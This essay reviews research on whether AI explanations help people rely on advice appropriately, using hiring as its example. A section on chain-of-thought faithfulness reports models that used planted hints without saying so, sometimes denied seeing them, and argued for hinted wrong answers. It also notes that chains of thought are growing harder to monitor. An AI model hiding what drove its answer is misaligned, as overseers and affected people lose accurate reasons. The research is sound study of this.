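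Even that one decision is uncertain, because the better studies found smaller effects. Among studies at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. When Haag left out only the four studies at high risk, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed significance. (Haag calls the effect in the middle group significant although its interval includes zero, so those figures don't quite fit together.) These results don't prove that explanations have no effect on accuracy. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, which few researchers can afford.

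The type of explanation did not matter much either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation helps if its form suits the task. For instance, a counterfactual might help a job applicant improve his chances but slow down a recruiter who has to sort CVs quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it, because it did not classify the studies by how well the explanation suited the task.

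The two meta-analyses also differ in what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence figures as explanations, while Haag counted advice with a confidence figure as advice without explanation. If confidence figures help people, including them in the comparison group makes explanations look less useful, though only compared with something that is easy to provide.

A more basic limit is that both meta-analyses measured accuracy, so the average effect could be near zero even if explanations led people to accept more of both good and bad advice. That would matter in hiring, because applicants who lose out through wrong scores aren't helped when employers accept correct scores for others.

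### Explanations in conversation

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured both effects. They asked 306 people to judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. Participants decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. The AI judged seven of the ten applicants correctly, while people working without it in a pilot study judged about six correctly.

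One group saw only the AI's advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the application to see how the AI would respond. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chat. In a fourth group, the chat also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with the three features they themselves had considered most important. The researchers later added a fifth group, whose members could ask an assistant based on the language model GPT-4 questions in their own words.

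| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat with prompts | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switches to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance (accepting right advice) | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

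All four forms of explanation made people much more likely to defer to the AI. Only the scripted chat made them significantly more likely to accept correct advice, but all four made them significantly less likely to reject wrong advice. The differences in accuracy were not significant, so in this case, at least, average accuracy hid a large change in behaviour.

The exact effect sizes need some caution because each person met only three wrong recommendations, and the measure of resistance uses only those that contradicted a correct first decision. The averages also don't fit together well. People given only advice switched after 31 per cent of disagreements, but the two reliance measures imply 35 per cent for right advice and 43 per cent for wrong advice. Perhaps people who never faced a particular kind of disagreement counted as zero. Still, all four groups with explanations differed from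 the advice-only group in the same direction.

He and colleagues had expected conversation to give people a better understanding of the AI than a dashboard would, and so to make their reliance more appropriate. The results supported neither hypothesis. Explanations raised trust that the system is understandable and predictable, but not trust in its competence or trust in general.

People who trusted the AI more, or felt they understood it better, resisted wrong advice less. The correlations were modest, between about −0.14 and −0.29 for understanding and around −0.2 for trust. They don't show which came first, and trusting people may simply score high on everything. But if a feeling of understanding helped people notice errors, one would expect its correlation with resisting wrong advice to be positive.

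He and colleagues also tested understanding by asking people which features mattered most and comparing their answers with the AI's ranking. People who understood the ranking better made more accurate decisions, with a correlation of 0.33, but they too resisted wrong advice less. The language model's users understood the ranking least of all the groups given explanations, although its fluent answers should have been the easiest to follow. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people mistake a plausible account for an understanding of how something works.

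### How one explanation can help and harm at once

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, an online experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, explains in more detail why explanations have mixed effects. In the experiment, 200 people sorted items by price with the help of an AI, and some saw which features had influenced its advice. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects on how often people abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice.

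Transparency directly reduced such mistakes. But it also made people think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with more mistakes. There was no comparable pattern for right advice. Matschak and colleagues did not vary trust or responsibility directly, so their statistical model can't prove that either caused people to accept wrong advice. If this account is right, designers should look for explanations that reduce mistakes without making the AI seem more competent or more responsible for the result, and should not try to make explanations more persuasive.

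The experiment also suggests that a sense of responsibility matters independently of trust. A recruiter who has little trust in the system may still leave a bad score uncorrected because she can cite a detailed chart if anyone complains.

### What it costs to check

A recruiter can treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable, or she can make the effort to use it to check the score. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether to engage with explanations by weighing the effort against the benefits. On this account, overreliance is often a reasonable response to explanations that are hard to use, and not just a cognitive weakness.

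The reasoning can be put into a rough formula. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × value of finding it > cost of the check.

Suppose the recruiter thinks one score in ten is wrong and would spend up to twenty minutes to avoid a wrong decision. If an explanation directs her to a page of the application where she can detect 80 per cent of errors, checking it is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes. The check takes half a minute, so she does it. Comparing a bar chart with the CV might take five minutes and reveal only half of the errors. That check is worth one minute, so she skips it and relies on the score.

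An explanation can also change the other terms in ways that discourage the checks it makes possible. If a professional-looking chart convinces her that only one score in fifty is wrong, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 minutes, less than the half-minute it takes, so she skips it. She also skips it if she feels that the system is responsible for the result and would therefore spend only five minutes to avoid a wrong decision, which makes the check worth 0.4 minutes. Matschak and colleagues describe these two harmful effects.

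Real recruiters don't do this calculation, and they may misjudge every term. Effort also isn't the only obstacle. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who received only advice took 22 minutes on average, compared with 34 for those with the dashboard, about 50 for those with scripted chats and 62 for those with the language model. The groups with explanations spent more time and still accepted more wrong advice. Most of the explanations described how the AI had reached its answer, and none could show whether that particular applicant would repay the loan. The formula covers this case too, since a check that can't find the error is useless however little effort it takes, but here the company would have to provide better evidence rather than a more convenient interface.

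If this account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance where they make errors easy to see and people care about the result. They should do little where the answer is as hard to judge with the explanation as without it. This would also explain why average effects are so small, because most experiments on loans, incomes or prices use explanations that don't make the answer easier to judge.

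### Ranges instead of single examples

Explanations that give people more information about a model may make its output more useful. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* compared four groups, totaling 236 people, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI. One group saw no explanation, and another saw how important each feature was. A third saw an ordinary counterfactual, a single set of changes that would have lowered the AI's price by €50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges of values instead.

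The two-feature hiring formula, 30 + 6 × years of experience + 4 × level of English, illustrates the difference. An applicant with four years' experience and English at level 3 scores 66, above the cut-off of 60, and gets an invitation. The recruiter might learn from an ordinary counterfactual that the applicant would have missed the cut-off with two years' experience. An interval counterfactual could cover a range of hypothetical applicants, showing her that anyone with one to two years' experience and English at level 2 or 3 would have missed it.

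In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, people shown interval counterfactuals estimated house prices more accurately than people shown no explanations. The other two kinds of explanation did not significantly improve accuracy. When participants later chose whether they or the AI should price each of 30 houses, the interval group also chose the AI more often. This was probably sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

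The study's claim that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior is too strong. They had a significant advantage over no explanation, but not over the other explanations, and they did not help people predict the AI's output for a new house. Above all, every participant used the same model, and its accuracy never changed, so the study cannot show whether the interval group would have relied less on a worse model. An explanation that simply made people more trusting would have produced the same result.

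### Making people think first

If people accept advice without thinking because it comes with an explanation, designers can try to make them consider it more carefully. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with "cognitive forcing functions", such as having people decide for themselves before they see the advice. According to He and colleagues, these measures made people engage more thoughtfully with advice and explanations and reduced overreliance.

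Deciding first does not solve the problem by itself. Zhang et al. and He et al. had all their participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice, yet in the loan experiment explanations still led many of them to give up a correct answer. The prompts to compare the AI's reasons with their own made no significant difference. If the recruiter judges first, she can compare the score with her own judgement, so a wrong score is more likely to surprise her, but she still has to find out whether she or the score is wrong.

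Forcing people to think also takes time, and a recruiter would spend most of that time on correct scores. It would make more sense to slow her down only when she is likely to make a mistake.

### Explaining only when trust is low

The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* followed this idea. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. They first decided alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and finally learned the correct answer. After each of 30 cases, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

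Trust at the start of a case strongly predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The researchers therefore chose explanations to counter the likely mistake. When trust was at 4 or below, people saw a short text supporting the AI's answer, and when it was above 8, they saw reasons why the answer might be wrong.

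When the person and the AI initially disagreed and trust was low, the supporting texts reduced rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31 per cent and improved accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

The doctors made less accurate decisions when they saw supporting texts in every case than when they saw none. The benefit of explanations depended on when people saw them. An experiment that gives one group explanations throughout can't detect this.

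The researchers also tested delays without any explanation. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced the total number of mistakes, counting both bad advice followed and good advice rejected. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help, because a delay gives sceptical people no new reason to consider the advice.

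These are among the most encouraging results so far, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The largest improvements also come from comparing only decisions made when trust was low or high. If an explanation restores someone's trust, that person's later decisions are no longer in the low-trust comparison, so the decisions left in each group may not be alike. When the researchers included all disagreements, the improvements were smaller but still appeared in nearly every setting.

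The method would be hard to use in hiring. The participants learned the right answer after every case, so their trust could follow the AI's record, but a recruiter never learns how most rejected applicants would have done. The recruiter would also have to report how much she trusts the system after every CV, because attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour were not accurate enough.

A more serious objection is that the system responds to the recruiter's level of trust, whether or not its advice is right. If her trust is low because the system keeps marking down people with career breaks, she may give up a justified doubt after reading a text that supports its next score. Yet the supporting texts helped most in the study where the AI was overconfident and slightly less accurate than unaided participants (64 against 67 per cent). This may be because a text about a science question contains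 facts that people can check against what they know. The recruiter could check much less in a text about why an applicant would make a poor clerk.

### What this means for calibration

An explanation calibrates reliance if it widens the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. There is little evidence that explanations generally do this. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In experiments by Hunsicker and colleagues and by He and colleagues, explanations mainly made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. If a company wants its recruiters to know which scores to doubt, there is better evidence for giving them well-tested confidence figures than explanations. Even with these figures, recruiters can outperform the system only if they have knowledge it lacks.

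Explanations may still help people follow good advice and reject bad advice when people can easily use them to check the advice, or when they appear just as someone is about to make a particular mistake. The evidence for this comes from a handful of studies, mostly of tasks unlike hiring.

An experiment could test the two claims together. Recruiters would judge applicants whose performance the researchers already know, because an employer once hired a random sample regardless of score. One group would see only the system's recommendations, and a second would also see its confidence. A third would get faithful bar charts, and a fourth would get faithful explanations that point to the lines of the CV each recommendation is based on. Half the recommendations would be wrong, and an attentive reader could catch only some of these errors from the CV.

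If explanations generally help people judge when to rely on advice, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice should widen in both groups that get them. If explanations mainly persuade, acceptance of both kinds of advice should rise by similar amounts. If the effort of checking is what matters, the gap should widen mainly in the fourth group, and only for errors that the CV reveals. The researchers could also pay half of the recruiters in each group a bonus for every correct decision, which should make them check more.

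The comparison with confidence figures is essential because they are cheaper to provide than explanations. The researchers should also ask only half of the recruiters for their own judgement before showing the advice. Most of the experiments above asked every participant to judge first, but recruiters at work may look at the score first.

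## Can people tell a sound explanation from an empty or false one?

Suppose the hiring system is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and the recruiter finds the explanation convincing for 76 of those 80. How much this should reassure her depends on the explanations for the other 20. If explanations are faithful and she reads them well, she will often recognise a wrong score by the bad reasons behind it, and perhaps only 4 of the 20 will convince her. A score with a convincing explanation is then right in 76 of 80 cases, or 95 per cent. But if the software produces equally convincing explanations for 18 of the 20 wrong scores, the figure is 76 of 94, or 81 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent she could expect without reading any explanations.

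An explanation can justify trust only if it is faithful and the reader can respond to its quality. Researchers have tested readers with explanations that were empty, selective or false.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In an old experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the stated reason was having to make copies, which is no reason to go first.

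Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother using a mock-up of a nutrition app. In the scenario, the mother wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, such as that the algorithm used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs. The other ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed these details because the algorithm took them into account.

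| Out of ten people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and describe these results without testing them for significance. The empty explanations also weren't quite empty, because one promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. Some people said they chose the salad to get the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them rather than the appearance of a reason.

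Even so, the study is a good reason to add a group that receives empty explanations to experiments on trust. Most of the experiments described earlier compared explanations with no explanations, so some of the trust they found may have come from the mere presence of text.

However, the content of an explanation does affect people's trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants in an image classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. Random highlighting also lowered trust in one of Papenmeier and colleagues' classifiers. People seem to notice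 when reasons look odd, and nothing in the nutrition app looked odd.

### A bail model that used race and gender

A false explanation that looks sensible is harder to detect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict who is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender and to use earlier jail time and missed court dates.

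The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two facts. Because the model consisted of if-then rules, they could show it directly to some students. The others saw one of three simplified descriptions. Of the 47 students, 41 said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would deploy it |
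|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A description with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| A description with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| A description with jail and court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

A description can omit race and still reproduce nearly all of the model's outputs because other facts are correlated with race. Suppose a hiring model rejects the 20 of 100 applicants who have had a career break. Of these, 19 are also out of work, as is one applicant who has never had a break. The explanation "The system rejects people who are out of work" then gives the right result for 98 of the 100 applicants, but it is false. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that when two features always occur together, an explanation can agree with the model every time and still mislead. Agreement with a model's outputs is a common measure of how good an explanation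 is, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful to what produced those outputs.

With about ten students for each version, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10 and 70 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. The students were not careless, since they rejected the model whenever they could see race and gender in it. The researchers had also warned them that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes. The students could judge whether the stated reasons were acceptable, but they had no way to check whether the model actually used them.

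Six more students could explore different descriptions, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that readers do better when they can choose what to ask.

### Right and wrong answers from a language model

Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and had honest explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations written to make them look right. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

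In about 65 per cent of cases, participants relied mainly on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, which was not a significant difference. The published figures imply that the true difference is probably below 0.2 points. When participants relied mainly on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

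The comparison makes explanations look somewhat worse than it should. Participants who recognized a wrong answer would probably have said they distrusted it because of their own knowledge, so the ratings they attributed to the explanation come disproportionately from questions where they could not tell whether the answer was right. People trusted misleading explanations about one point less on easy questions than on hard ones. A recruiter judging an unfamiliar kind of career is like someone facing a hard question.

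Every answer in this experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show that the explanations raised trust. The loan experiment by He and colleagues did include a group that got no explanations, and that group resisted wrong advice far better than people who could ask a language model questions.

### Testing the reasons a language model gives

An employer could replace the scoring model with a language model that reads the whole CV and writes its own reasons. Many current models, called reasoning models, also produce a long text in which they work through a problem before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether it is one by planting a hint:

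1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 100 questions and mentions the hint on 25 of them, its score is 25 per cent. In hiring, the hint could be a note that the manager doubts the applicant. Suppose the model recommends inviting the applicant without the note and rejecting them with it, but gives only their limited experience as its reason. That reason may be true, but it was equally true without the note, so the explanation leaves out what changed the recommendation.

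Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. Some hints were answers suggested by a supposed expert, and others were patterns in the position of the right answer in earlier examples. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the hints changed the models' answers significantly, but the reasoning never mentioned them. Later research found that some reasoning models explicitly denied seeing a hint they had used.

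In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. Some hints included a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. For these, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it. A reader who takes length as a sign of care would therefore have trusted the less faithful reasoning more. The reasoning was also less faithful on harder questions, where readers most need help.

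Anthropic tried to make Claude's explanations more faithful by training it on difficult mathematics and programming problems, so that it would make more use of its reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first, but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time, and often argued for the wrong answer instead. In one illustration, a model asked what increases the risk of cancer sees a hint that the answer is fish, and writes a long justification for that answer.

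Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were artificial. The models could also answer the questions without much reasoning. On a task it could solve only by writing out the steps, a model might have to state what it relied on.

### Newer measurements, and a dispute about what they measure

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints they had used much more often than Anthropic's results would suggest, at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

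The models mentioned some hints much less often than others. When the hint was the user's own opinion, they mentioned it only 53.9 per cent of the time. A recruiter who types "I don't think she's suitable, what do you think?" gives this kind of hint. The recruiter may get her own opinion back with reasons attached and treat it as a second opinion.

By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their working texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Many users read only the final answer. An employer that keeps the working text could let an auditor compare it with the final answer.

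R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice the 39 per cent that Anthropic had found for a model of the same name. The difference may partly come from how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. A model might mention the hint in passing and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and judges can disagree about whether that counts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that consisted of the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Young concludes that a single faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model. Still, the two results for R1 are about 36 points apart, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

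A more basic objection is that an explanation can leave out a hint without being false. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a language model performs a great many calculations in parallel, so any step-by-step account in words has to omit most of them. The test may therefore mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. The 2026 version of the paper supports this with experiments. Models with more room to reason mentioned hints much more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. For some models, more than half of the texts classed as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint were faithful by other tests. The paper claims only that a missing mention does not prove an explanation unfaithful, not that all such reasoning is faithful.

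This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of how a model works, but it is less reassuring for the applicant. Every explanation leaves something out. Still, if the manager's doubts turned an invitation into a rejection, the applicant most needs to know about those doubts, because he can't contest a reason he never sees, whether the explanation is false or merely incomplete.

Incomplete written reasoning can help reveal a general problem, even if it is a poor basis for trusting one particular answer. Suppose a manager's improper remark affects the results of ten applicants who fail, and the model mentions the remark in only four of those cases. An auditor who reads enough cases will discover that such remarks influence the results, but the other six applicants will have the wrong idea of why they failed.

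### Faithful explanation at the end of 2026

More capable models will not necessarily explain themselves more faithfully. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, no longer aims mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, which has proved difficult. The team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

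One concern is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out how. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its predecessors. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model depends less on written reasoning to reach an answer, readers have less reason to expect the text to show what led to that answer.

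Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Some of its tools translate this activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a translation is itself an explanation, so somebody has to test whether it is faithful too. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which a recruiter, unlike a developer, normally doesn't have.

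### What readers can check for themselves

Readers who can't inspect a model may still be able to check its claims. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested whether information about sources helps. Its 21 participants compared pairs of short answers to search questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the other drew on partly relevant documents or only on what a language model had learned in training. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful notes added. Depending on the question, the notes listed the supporting passages, linked each claim to its source, or pointed out what an answer had left out.

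Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 with notes. Links from individual claims to sources changed the most participants' minds.

Even with the notes, participants failed to favour the better answer in 135 comparisons, including some they judged a tie. Many preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some thought sources unnecessary for questions of opinion. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because participants could see from the notes which answer had no traceable source, and the researchers had defined the worse answer largely by that lack. Six people who completed every set of questions supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

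Outside the laboratory, the notes may be false. Łajewska and Balog cite earlier research that found generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations. A link helps a recruiter only if she opens it and the page supports the claim. An unopened link gives her no more information than the nutrition app's remark that the algorithm needed the user's data.

Visible inconsistencies could be another warning sign. Martens and colleagues point out that some feature attribution methods rely on random sampling, so two runs on the same case and model can list different features as important. Suppose one chart attributes the rejected applicant's score to his experience and another attributes it to his English. A recruiter who saw both would know not to rely on either, but the software normally shows her only one. The vendor could run the method several times and display a warning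 when the results disagree. Agreement would not show that the explanation is correct, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

People can also overlook a visible inconsistency, as Hunsicker and colleagues' participants seem to have done when charts contradicted the CVs. Having software compare the chart with the CV and mark the line where they conflict may be safer.

The recruiter still can't tell from any of this whether a reason that fits the CV is the one that produced the score. Someone who can rerun the system has to test that, much as researchers do with hints. An auditor could take 200 CVs, add a career break to each and change nothing else. If the scores fall by ten points on average while the explanations still mention only experience and grades, the explanations are leaving out a factor that affected the scores, however sensible they look.

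## Can one rule on explanation serve every situation?

An auditor who finds that a hiring system marks people down for career breaks can compare this with what the company told applicants. But whether the company broke a rule depends on what it had to tell them. Legislators could impose the same duty on everyone, such as naming the five factors that counted most against a person. Or they could require an explanation that suits the person and the decision, and leave the company to work out what that is.

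### Fixed and tailored duties

A fixed duty makes companies comparable. If every employer has to list the same kind of factors, a regulator can collect the lists, rerun the systems and find out whose lists are wrong. A company also can't switch to a different kind of explanation after an awkward result on the grounds that it would be more helpful. But an explanation that suits one person can mislead another, as the recruiter's bar chart would mislead the rejected applicant about how much experience he needs.

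A tailored duty avoids this, but it lets the company choose what to explain, and the company can use the applicant's needs to justify the choice that suits it. Suppose the two-feature formula also takes off eight points for a career break. An applicant with two years' experience, English at level 5 and a break then scores 54, six points short of an invitation. He would have scored 60 with a third year of experience, or 62 without the break. The company can tell him only about the experience and argue that this is more useful to him because he can't undo the break. That is true if he wants to apply again, but he never learns about the deduction for the break, which is the part he could contest.

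### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a Manchester health research centre asked 36 members of the public how much explanations matter. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes the method, a citizens' jury, in which ordinary people hear and discuss evidence for several days before reaching a conclusion. Two juries of 18, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, sat for five days each and heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations.

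The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use they chose between three systems. System A was right in 75 per cent of cases, and anyone could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was right in 85 per cent, and people could know which factors mattered but not how. System C was right in 95 per cent and gave no explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes.

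| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A (75% accurate, full explanation) | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Chose B (85% accurate, partial explanation) | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| Chose C (95% accurate, no explanation) | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |
| Thought it very or fairly important that the individual gets an explanation | 28% | 36% | 67% | 72% |

The jurors mostly considered what people could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant could improve his chances next time or challenge the decision, and an offender could learn what to work on. A patient with a stroke needs fast treatment, and doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed it. Jurors also cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted there is a single best person for a job. They worried more about bias outside medicine, where the data more often reflect somebody's opinion.

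Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law giving everyone an explanation in all circumstances may go against people's preferences and interests, and that rules should differ by field. No juror thought an explanation was necessary in every context. But the votes are weaker evidence for field-specific rules than the table suggests. The majority for system B in recruitment came from Coventry, where 14 of 18 jurors chose it, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems. More than a third of jurors also thought an explanation was at least fairly important for kidney patients, although nearly all of them chose the system that gave none. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the juries' findings differently, using the idea of ambivalence.

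The design may also have favoured accuracy in medicine. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after strokes. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or offenders. The ICO and the institute add that the questions may have led jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. One juror compared kidney patients to lottery winners, who only need to know that they have won, but a patient whom the system wrongly passed over might also want to know why.

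The biggest problem is that the organizers told jurors that explanations reduce accuracy. They did this to force a clear choice, and they acknowledge that some experts consider it a false dichotomy. Rudin's evidence suggests that simple models often do as well as complex ones on data in tables, which many recruitment and criminal justice systems would use. Where that is so, an employer can provide explanations without extra errors, and we can't tell from the jury's vote whether people would still give up explanations. A majority vote also doesn't settle whether there should be a right to an explanation, since that right mainly protects the few people the system gets wrong.

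### What professionals and buyers want

In March 2019 the ICO and the institute also held three round tables, for data scientists, senior executives, and lawyers and data protection officers. Many participants thought that who receives the explanation matters as much as the field. In a hospital, for instance, the doctor may need an explanation more than the patient does. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked what they would give up for it.

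Executives at the round tables thought that companies could comply with explanation requirements. They suspected that some used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. That suspicion is a reason to be wary of letting companies decide for themselves what is feasible. Data scientists said that an explanation should give the true reasons for a decision and not misrepresent them to appease someone. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from the private sector.

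*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) later put 468 people in the position of the buyer. They chose between three systems, with the same accuracy levels as the juries', for one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The odds of preferring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high for medicine as for hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice. If half of the people buying for a hospital chose the most accurate system, for example, about 35 per cent of those buying for an employer would.

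This agrees with the juries about medicine, but criminal justice did not stand out from hiring. The field and two other factors that the researchers varied together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's choices. People's general readiness to trust technology correlated more closely with their choices (0.33), though they answered the questions about trust after choosing. Most of the disagreement was therefore within fields, and a separate rule for each field would not resolve it.

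Another factor was wording. Some participants read that a system was right in 95 per cent of cases, and others that it was wrong in 5 per cent. The wording did not change which system they chose, but those who read the positive version rated their system as more competent and trusted it more. A company that is free to word its own explanations can use this effect to raise trust without lying.

### Stakes, expertise and timing

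Rules often demand more explanation where more is at stake. This makes sense for people who want to contest a serious decision, but it is less clear that higher stakes make a system's users more careful with its advice. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in virtual creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms. Participants judged 40 images alone, then again with an AI's recommendations, of which 28 were right and 12 wrong.

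For 24 participants the disease was mild, and they could lose a £1.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes. For the other 28 it was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and the required accuracy was higher. Everyone got £4.50 in the end. The second group took longer to decide with the AI, but were no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. The two groups reported the same trust in the AI.

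When little was at stake, people who took longer were better at sticking to a correct judgement against wrong advice. Each standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds that they would do so by 3.09. For the high-stakes group, Johnson's model multiplies this by a further 0.32:

3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1.0.

Extra time therefore made no difference to the high-stakes participants. Johnson says they deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but these figures suggest only that thinking longer stopped helping. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement and handed responsibility to the AI.

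The AI in this experiment gave no explanations, so it is unknown whether they would have helped. But the result counts against a simple rule that users need only more information and time when the stakes are high. A recruiter hiring a head of finance may study the AI's score for longer and still defer to it.

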